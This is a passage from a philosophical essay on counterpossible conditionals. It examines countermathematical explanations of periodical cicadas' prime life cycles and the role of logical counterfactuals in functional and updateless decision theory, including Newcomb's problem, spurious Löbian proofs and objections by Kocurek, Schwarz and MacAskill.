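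One could answer that matching clothes are an accident, whereas 13 measures the length of the life cycle. But measurement seems to make the number we assign depend on the life cycle, rather than making the life cycle depend on the number. If 13 somehow changed, we might find that it was no longer a good measure of that life cycle.

Fraser reports that Lange suggested the difficulty is smaller for Aristotelian realists, who hold that mathematics studies properties of physical systems themselves. On their view there is no separate realm of numbers, and so no morphism that could fail. Fraser replies that a physical system can change its mathematical properties, so the connection could still fail. He adds that we still could not find out what an impossible change would do.

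Baron and colleagues assume that the conditionals are true and look only for a procedure that gives that result. They do not claim to justify holding the morphism fixed, and they "pass the buck" on justification to whoever defends the counterfactual theory. The objection therefore does not refute what they set out to show. But because they designed the procedure to make the conditionals come out true, its results are no evidence that the cicadas depend on primeness.

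Knowles concludes that the theory needs a real relation by which physical facts depend on mathematical ones. The relation would have to be selective, or a change to 13 would affect far more than cicadas. It would also have to pick out the right mathematical fact. A 13-year life cycle is also a 156-month life cycle, and 156 is not prime. The explanation works just as well in months, with predators on 24-month and 36-month cycles, so it is unclear whether the cicadas depend on a fact about 13 or one about 156. Knowles considers the reply that we might prefer 13 because the year is a biologically significant unit, but argues that if the dependence is a basic fact with no further explanation, biologists who chose the right number for such reasons would have done so by luck.

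Baron and colleagues mention alternatives to the morphism in a note, including logical entailment and the idea that mathematical facts partly constitute physical systems. They also consider making the link a relation of counterfactual dependence, but say that this might be circular.

### Structural equations

"How Mathematics Can Make a Difference" then puts the explanation into a structural equation model, a network of variables in which an equation sets each dependent variable's value from the values of its inputs. Researchers commonly use such models to represent causes. The cicada model has 20 variables, labelled A to T. Each stands for a statement and is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A dependent variable takes the smallest of its inputs' values, so it is 1 only if all its inputs are 1.

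For example, S = min(P, Q, R), where:

- P is "13 is prime";
- Q is "17 is prime";
- R is "a prime is coprime with every other number", meaning that they share no factor above 1 (strictly, this should be every smaller number, since 13 and 26 share the factor 13);
- S is "13 and 17 are each coprime with both 2 and 3".

The last variable, T, is "cicadas will evolve life cycles of 13 and 17". Another variable, I, is "there is a 2-year predator". If we set I to 0, T becomes 0. This fits the model's biology, because with only the 3-year predator, 14-year and 16-year cycles would be better than 13-year ones, though 17 would still be best. If we set S to 0, T also becomes 0. Since S is a dependent variable, we disconnect it from its equation, as we would in a causal model, and leave P, Q and R at 1.

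A simpler model concerns honeycomb. A is the claim that hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total perimeter, B is the claim that bees are under evolutionary pressure to build the largest cells with the least wax, and C is the claim that bees will evolve to build hexagonal cells. The equation is C = min(A, B). If circles were the most efficient shape instead, A would be 0 and so would C.

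As Baron and colleagues stress, the equations treat mathematical and physical variables in exactly the same way, but this does not show that physical facts depend on mathematical ones. We could add Fermat's Last Theorem as a third input to C, and in the new model honeycomb would depend on it too. We can test by experiment whether a physical cause belongs in an equation, for example by removing a predator and watching what happens, but we can't remove a theorem. The equations therefore presuppose the dependence, much as the morphism does.

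The model also treats a missing premise as if it were a missing cause. When A is 0, Baron and colleagues conclude that it no longer follows that the bees will build hexagons. But C = 0 means that they will *not* build hexagons, which is a stronger claim. Setting S to 0 while P, Q and R are all true is also contradictory, because together they logically imply S. The first half of the method introduced multiplication* to avoid this sort of contradiction.

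Baron and colleagues also suggest that one piece of mathematics underlies both cases, the method of Lagrange multipliers, which finds the best value of a quantity under a constraint. Suppose a farmer has fencing of length c and wants the largest rectangular paddock, with sides x and y. The method finds the points where xy + λ(2x + 2y − c) is stationary, λ being an extra variable, and gives x = y = c/4, a square. They propose that changing this mathematics would change the optimum for bees and cicadas together. This is doubtful for cicadas. The method requires, as they say themselves, functions with continuous derivatives, and a function defined only for whole numbers of years doesn't have them. The gap between meetings with a 2-year predator jumps from 12 years to 26 and back to 14 as the cycle goes from 12 to 13 to 14 years.

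Halpern (2025), in *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, uses impossible worlds in causal models for a different purpose. On his account, what counts as an explanation depends on what a person already knows. He asks why 4373 is the sum of two squares. One answer is that it equals 62² + 23². Another is that it is prime and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, which is enough by a theorem of Fermat's. A person who doesn't know that 4373 is prime may consider it possible that it isn't, so Halpern includes models in which it isn't. With the models he thinks reasonable for a typical person, the answer from Fermat's theorem is an explanation and the direct sum is only a partial one. Because he includes only a few variables, he doesn't have to decide what else would be true if 4373 were not prime. This approach makes good sense of impossible suppositions for people who are uncertain,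 but it helps less with the cicadas, because we already know that 13 is prime and want to know whether anything physical depends on it.

### Whether such conditionals explain anything

Kasirzadeh argues that countermathematicals bring no explanatory benefit. She says we don't know what the world would be like if 2 + 2 were not 4. By contrast, we can explore various situations in which Suzy doesn't throw her rock, and causal counterfactuals help people to predict and control events. On control, Baron and colleagues answer that nobody can change the past either, yet we still learn from asking how it might have gone. The complaint about exploring is more serious because, as the counts of the predators' years show, it is unclear what would happen to a 2-year predator if 13 had new factors.

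She would rather vary the ecology and hold the mathematics fixed. If ecological limits had kept cicadas to cycles of 14 to 16 years, they would not have 13-year cycles. The mathematics then acts as a constraint, an idea she takes from Lange. Given the actual limits, an optimal cycle has to be prime. But her conditional is true simply because 13 is outside the range, and it would be true whether or not 13 was prime, so only the idea of a constraint accounts for primeness.

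Kuorikoski (2021), in *There Are No Mathematical Explanations*, goes further. He argues that if explanation rests on dependence in the world, there cannot be mathematical explanations, because physical facts cannot intelligibly depend on mathematical ones and we could not discover it if they did. In his view, the supposed examples either describe abstractly how a physical system is organised or give us a new way of conceiving what we wanted to explain. In a summary of a talk, he calls what we gain in the purest cases formal understanding, meaning understanding of our tools of reasoning and not of the world. Anyone who thinks we can explain something just by showing that it had to happen will reject his starting point. Povich accepts that explanation should concern relations in the world, but defends a conventionalist account that he thinks avoids the objection.

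### Baron's later theory

Even if some countermathematicals are true, we still need a theory of which ones explain. Sam Baron proposed one in *Counterfactual Scheming* (2020), which Povich sets out and criticises. On Baron's account, a countermathematical explains if it is an instance of a general scheme whose instances are all true and which covers cases that fall under different laws of nature. He adds a condition to exclude schemes whose success is due to an underlying physical change.

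His second case is an engine with small gears of 2 to 9 teeth and large gears of 12 to 18, where large gears with 13 or 17 teeth cause the least wear. Like the cicada case, it fits the scheme "if these numbers had not been coprime with those, the periods would have been different", although the cicada case involves natural selection and the engine case involves mechanics.

Povich tests Baron's theory against three requirements. An account should make sense of the necessity that some of these explanations reveal, distinguish them from explanations that merely use mathematics, and get the direction of explanation right. He illustrates the necessity with Terry, who fails to untie a trefoil knot. Terry was bound to fail because it is mathematically impossible to untie that knot without cutting it. Baron's theory doesn't account for this sort of necessity.

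The other two requirements involve a 12.59-foot flagpole that casts a 15-foot shadow when the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon. The explanation of the shadow's length uses trigonometry, but everyone in the debate agrees that it is not extra-mathematical. Baron's theory seems to count it as extra-mathematical, because "if tan 40° had not equalled 12.59/15, the shadow would not have been 15 feet long" fits a scheme that also covers a triangular canvas with the same proportions, where different laws apply. His extra condition also seems to exclude the cicadas, because how often the cycles coincide is a physical matter, and changing it would affect the cicadas and the gears alike. Dropping the condition would include the cicadas, but then the flagpole would certainly count too.

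The scheme also works in reverse. If tan 40° had been different, the flagpole would not have been 12.59 feet tall, but its shadow does not explain its height. The 2017 method has the same difficulty, because we can hold the height fixed and let the shadow change, or hold the shadow fixed and let the height change. In the ordinary case, causation settles the direction of explanation. Povich thinks Baron relies too much on unification and too little on relations in the world. His alternative, the Narrow Ontic Counterfactual Account, appeals to such relations and aims to meet all three requirements.

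### Explaining without countermathematicals

Fraser keeps the idea that explanations reveal what things depend on, but he does not think physical facts depend on mathematical ones. His account uses iso-dependence, which holds between two facts when they depend on exactly the same things.

In the cicada case, we start from the fact that cicadas have life cycles of between 12 and 18 years that coincide as rarely as possible with every shorter cycle from 2 to 12 years. We already understand how this depends on natural selection by predators and on ecological limits such as soil temperature. We can prove in number theory that a cycle in that range has this property exactly when its length is 13 or 17 years. Whatever caused the cicadas to have such cycles therefore also caused them to have 13-year or 17-year ones. We learn what the life cycles depend on without supposing that 13 is composite.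 The resulting counterfactuals have possible antecedents. For example, if there had been no periodical predators, the cicadas would probably not have evolved these cycles.

Iso-dependence is symmetrical, so Fraser bases the direction of explanation on what we understand beforehand. He imagines architects who add bridges to a town one at a time, testing after each whether people can still cross every bridge exactly once. By a theorem of graph theory, this is possible only if zero or two of the town's landmasses have an odd number of bridges. The architects don't know the theorem, but if we know what they intended, we can use the theorem to explain why the town has zero or two such landmasses. Usually we would instead use the layout to explain whether such a crossing is possible.

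So whether a piece of mathematics explains something depends partly on who is asking, which will seem wrong to anyone who thinks explanation depends only on how the world is. Fraser accepts this for explanations of this kind, but holds that the physical fact's dependence on the mathematical one does not vary with what we know. He leaves open whether two facts that necessarily go together are one fact under two descriptions, since we can understand a fact under one description and still be puzzled by it under another. If they are the same fact, his view comes close to Kuorikoski's suggestion that mathematics gives us a new way of conceiving what we wanted to explain.

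## Logical counterfactuals in functional and updateless decision theory

Fraser explains the cicadas without supposing that 13 is composite. Some decision theorists, by contrast, have built an impossible supposition into their rule for making choices. They call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a logical counterfactual, and they usually introduce it through Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's problem

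In the version given in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent sees a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and left B empty if she predicted that the agent would take both.

Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what her action causes. The contents of B are already settled, so if p is the probability that B is full, taking only B is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more. She should therefore take both. Under evidential decision theory, she treats her action as evidence and takes one box, because people who take one box usually find it full. But she also lets mere correlations guide her choices. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking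 and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Under evidential decision theory, she should still not smoke.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent regards her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. The predictor has an accurate model of that function, so the prediction varies with the output, whereas the lesion does not. For Newcomb's problem this gives:

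- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000;
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) describes FDT as a generalisation of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent picks the best policy (a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation) without first updating on what it has observed. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) illustrates this with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if that is her policy, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, she always loses 25 cents, so under UDT she hides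 even a low one.

In a remark quoted in the online discussion *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, Soares recalls that Dai does not endorse FDT's use of causal-style graphs to evaluate options. Dai would prefer that an agent uncertain about logical facts condition on its algorithm's output. Under either approach, the agent has to consider outputs that its algorithm does not in fact give.

### Why the calculation needs a counterpossible

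If a function gives "one box" for a certain input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. So at least one of the two outputs the agent compares is mathematically impossible. If vacuism is true, every claim about what she would win given the impossible output is true, so the comparison is useless. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the "lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning" and call it the main drawback of FDT relative to causal decision theory.

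They consider avoiding the problem by having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different function. But the predictor modelled the function the agent actually uses. For the prediction to match the action, the agent would have to suppose that everyone who models her actual function predicts as if it behaved like the new one, which is the same impossible supposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version of FDT resembles the structural equation model of the cicadas. A variable for the function's output has arrows to the agent's action and to the prediction, and the agent evaluates an output by setting that variable directly. In both models, somebody has to supply the arrows. Researchers can discover causal arrows by observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no such method for logical arrows, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

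The two uses of impossible mathematics match fairly closely:

| | Cicadas | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| What we hold fixed | The ecology and as much arithmetic as possible | The rules of the game, the predictor's error rate and as much mathematics as possible |
| What we twiddle | The factors of 13 | The output of the agent's function |
| What links it to the world | The morphism from numbers to lengths of time | The physical systems that compute the function |
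| What ramifies | The life cycles | The action, the prediction and the contents of box B |

"How Mathematics Can Make a Difference" does not discuss decision theory. Kocurek (2024) makes the connection in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, where he lists the 2020 paper by Baron, Colyvan and Ripley among the accounts of counterpossibles that functional decision theory (FDT) could use. He groups it with other accounts that add to a causal model facts that could not have been otherwise.

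### A predictor with a different program

The method of holding fixed and twiddling does not settle every case that FDT needs. Suppose that the predictor never errs but runs her own program instead of a copy of the agent's. The agent's program calculates the expected values, the predictor's takes a shortcut, and a mathematician has proved that both give the same output for Newcomb's problem. The method does not settle whether the agent, when she supposes that her program gives a different output, should suppose that the predictor's does too.

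Multiplication* is a precedent for saying no. The products 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 are provably equal, but multiplication* changes the first to 13 and leaves the second at 12. Treating the agent's program in the same way means changing its output, leaving the predictor's output alone and giving up the theorem that they agree. The answer determines what the agent should do:

| | Take only B | Take both |
|---|---|---|
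| The predictor's output changes too | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| It stays the same and B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| It stays the same and B is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory holds the predictor's output fixed, so taking both boxes always gains an extra $1,000. An agent who follows this reasoning will take both boxes and find B empty, because the two programs do in fact agree.

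Yudkowsky and Soares clearly want the predictor's output to change. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators that may differ in design but give the same answers when they work properly. In FDT the agent alters a function, not a program, so the change reaches every program that computes the function. It therefore reaches the predictor if the two programs agree on every input, because mathematicians then count them as computing the same function. But if the programs agree on Newcomb's problem and differ on other inputs, they compute different functions that have the same value at one point, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 are different products with the same value. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms, which nobody has fully developed. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and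 Fallenstein 2015) leaves open what should happen to algorithms that correlate with the agent's without referring to it.

Under the 2017 method, the agent can hold fixed either the theorem that the programs agree or the output of the predictor's program. Multiplication* gives up general rules to keep individual products, whereas FDT has to keep the general theorem and let the predictor's output change. Baron and colleagues let one's interests decide what to hold fixed, but that is little help here, because the agent is interested in money, and wanting box B to be full is no reason to hold the theorem fixed.

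### Spurious proofs

An agent could use proofs to work out what follows from each of its possible outputs. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) describes a version of UDT, due to Vladimir Slepnev, in which the agent knows its own program and that of its world. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if my output is a, the result is u", and takes the action with the best proven result. In the example of the two programs, the agent can use the theorem that they agree, like any other theorem, to prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000.

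The "if" in these statements is the material conditional, which is true whenever its antecedent is false. An agent that can prove it will not take some action can therefore prove anything about the result of taking it. This is the counterpart of vacuism, and it can lead to bad choices.

Demski and Garrabrant give the standard example. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof that taking $5 leads to more than taking $10 does. If it finds one it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". The argument then goes:

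1. Suppose that P is provable. An agent that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the $5.
2. P is then true. The agent does get $5, and the part about taking $10 is true because the agent doesn't take it.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's own formal system can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

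So P is provable, and the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P spurious, though every step is valid. Thinking for longer would not help the agent.

In Slepnev's version, the agent collects a result for each action and compares them. Benson-Tilsen points out that the argument then works only if the agent knows enough about the order in which it searches for proofs. He also discusses a repair by Vladimir Nesov, known as "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take a given action, and if it finds one, it takes that action at once. If the formal system proves only truths, the agent will never find such a proof. Benson-Tilsen shows that for a simple class of agents that know their search order, only this strategy or an equivalent one guarantees the best result. He doesn't find it wholly satisfactory, because the agent seems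 to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could.

Soares and Fallenstein get a similar effect by having the agent look for proofs of the best outcome first. This works when the agent evaluates its own options, but not when it evaluates another program whose output it can work out. Their example is a program that always chooses Low, where High, Medium and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. The agent can prove that the program does not choose Medium, so it can also prove that if the program chose Medium, it would get 3. If the agent's search reaches Medium before High, it wrongly identifies Medium as best.

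Anyone explaining the cicadas can already prove that 13 is prime, so every conditional that begins "if 13 is not prime" is provable, whatever follows. When proof-based UDT works, it works because the agent cannot yet prove what it will do, so the approach doesn't help with explanation.

Some misleading proofs about an action do not depend on a proof that the agent will not take it. In the forum post *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 1 yields 10 if a standard system of arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove in that system that action 1 yields 10. If it took action 1, the system would prove that the result is 10, and so would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. The system therefore proves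 that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. Intuitively, it would get 10, because the system is consistent. Playing chicken doesn't help, because the system cannot prove that the agent will not take action 1.

Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do doesn't solve the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is nearly certain to take the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Since it would be insane if it went right, it expects going right to be disastrous, so it always goes left. The conditional's antecedent is now possible, but the conditional is still a poor basis for judging the right path.

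### Whether FDT needs an impossible supposition

Kocurek argues that most agents can avoid counterpossibles, because "the agent's algorithm" is ambiguous. "If the number of years in the cicadas' life cycle were not prime" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean "if 13 were not prime", which is impossible, or "if the cicadas' life cycle lasted a non-prime number of years", which is possible, since it might have lasted 14. Philosophers call the first reading *de re* (about the thing) and the second *de dicto* (about the description). "If the agent's algorithm gave another output" can be read both ways too. The *de re* reading is about the particular function she actually runs, so its antecedent is impossible. The *de dicto* reading is about whichever function she would be running, and she might have run another.

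Yudkowsky and Soares intend the *de re* reading. Kocurek thinks the *de dicto* reading is arguably enough for their verdicts, including taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. The *de dicto* reading also suits ordinary agents better, since people do not know exactly which function describes their decision-making. Schwarz had raised much the same point in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), asking why the agent should not simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option.

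The two readings coincide, given some modest further assumptions, if the agent meets a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ be the function that she actually runs. She must remain certain that she runs δ both when she supposes that her algorithm, whatever it is, recommends a certain act and when she supposes that δ recommends it. Few people meet this condition, though Kocurek suggests that someone might after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or after becoming convinced of a decision theory and certain of following it whatever it recommends. The condition is more reasonable to assume for an artificial agent that can read its own source code. FDT's developers had artificial agents in mind from the start, and for those that meet the condition, FDT still needs counterpossibles.

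The *de dicto* reading works well when the predictor has studied the agent, because if the agent had run a different function, the predictor would have studied that one instead. It works less well when two agents run the same function independently, like the calculators that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine humans and aliens building on different sides of the universe. If a human agent with such an alien twin had run a different function, the twin would presumably still have run the old one. To get FDT's verdict, the human must suppose that both agents run a different function. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Leong 2019) proposes something close to this, replacing the function in every process linked to it with a similar one that gives the other output. The result is consistent, but Leong has not yet specified what counts as similar, and one still has to know which processes are linked.

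### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

An agent who does need the impossible supposition must also assign probabilities under it, and Schwarz doubts that she can do so coherently. While supposing that her function gives another output, she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that it does not give that output. She is then certain of the axioms and also certain that something they imply is false, which the laws of probability forbid. Schwarz also asks whether supposing that FDT recommends a different act in one decision problem should change its recommendations in others. If it does, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

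Kocurek gives the simplest form of the worry about coherence. If an agent supposes that A is both true and not true, "A" and "not A" would each have probability 1, but their probabilities must add up to 1. He answers that "not" can belong either to the theorist's language or to the agent's. An intuitionist, for example, rejects the general law that every statement is either true or not true. We can describe her as less than certain of "A or not A" in her own sense of "not" and still assign probability 1 to the classical "A or not A". Likewise, an agent who supposes a contradiction can give probability 1 to "A and not A" as she uses the words, while the classical contradiction keeps probability 0. The laws of probability hold for the theorist's connectives, so the agent's probabilities don't violate them.

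This leads Kocurek to a general approach on which supposing something impossible means reinterpreting the words that state it. To evaluate a counterpossible, the agent considers interpretations that make the antecedent true and checks whether they also make the consequent true. Baron and colleagues reject a similar reading of "if 13 were not prime", but a decision-maker may have less reason to object, since she is trying to choose well rather than find out what the world depends on.

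The approach answers the objection about coherence, but Kocurek admits that it is not a complete theory. Very many interpretations are possible, and context has to determine which are reasonable. In the example of the two programs, the agent can reinterpret the statements about her own program alone or those about both programs, and either choice is coherent. Formal logic does not settle such questions either. In *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen 2026), for example, a model simply assigns truth values to sentences at worlds where classical logic fails, so the logic does not determine which conditionals about those worlds are true.

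### Explaining and choosing

FDT is less vulnerable than the theory of explanation to Knowles's objection that a morphism is only a similarity. A calculator that adds correctly does more than resemble addition. If the sum were different, a calculator that still worked properly would display a different number, because that is what working properly means. The same is true of a predictor who runs the agent's function, so there is a reason to keep the link between the function's output and the prediction, whatever verdict one wants.

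MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the foreign minus sign marks positive numbers, but different algorithms if it means what ours does. He thinks nothing about the machines themselves settles which interpretation is right, and that the same holds for a predictor and an agent. This conclusion seems too strong for a predictor who runs an exact copy of the agent's program and uses its output in the same way, but the argument raises a serious problem for predictors whose programs look very different from the agent's.

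He also points out that many predictors would not run the agent's algorithm. A predictor might only know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural interpretation, FDT would treat that as a correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although the boxes and payoffs are the same as when the predictor runs the algorithm.

The conditionals serve different purposes in explanation and in decision theory. Baron and colleagues could assume that their conditionals were true, because biologists already know how long the life cycles are, and a philosopher's choice of multiplication doesn't affect the insects. FDT's treatment of Newcomb's problem is in a similar position, because it stipulates both the case and the arrows. Soares and Levinstein say it is clear what the dependencies should be in all the problems they consider. Demski and Garrabrant point out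 more generally that correct counterfactuals are easy to write down from outside a problem, where one has already separated the agent from the rest of the world.

The agent doesn't start out knowing which choice is right. When the predictor runs a different program from hers, she has to know whether the prediction would change with her choice before she can tell which choice is better. If she assumed that taking one box was right and adjusted the conditional to fit, she would have made her decision without using the conditional.
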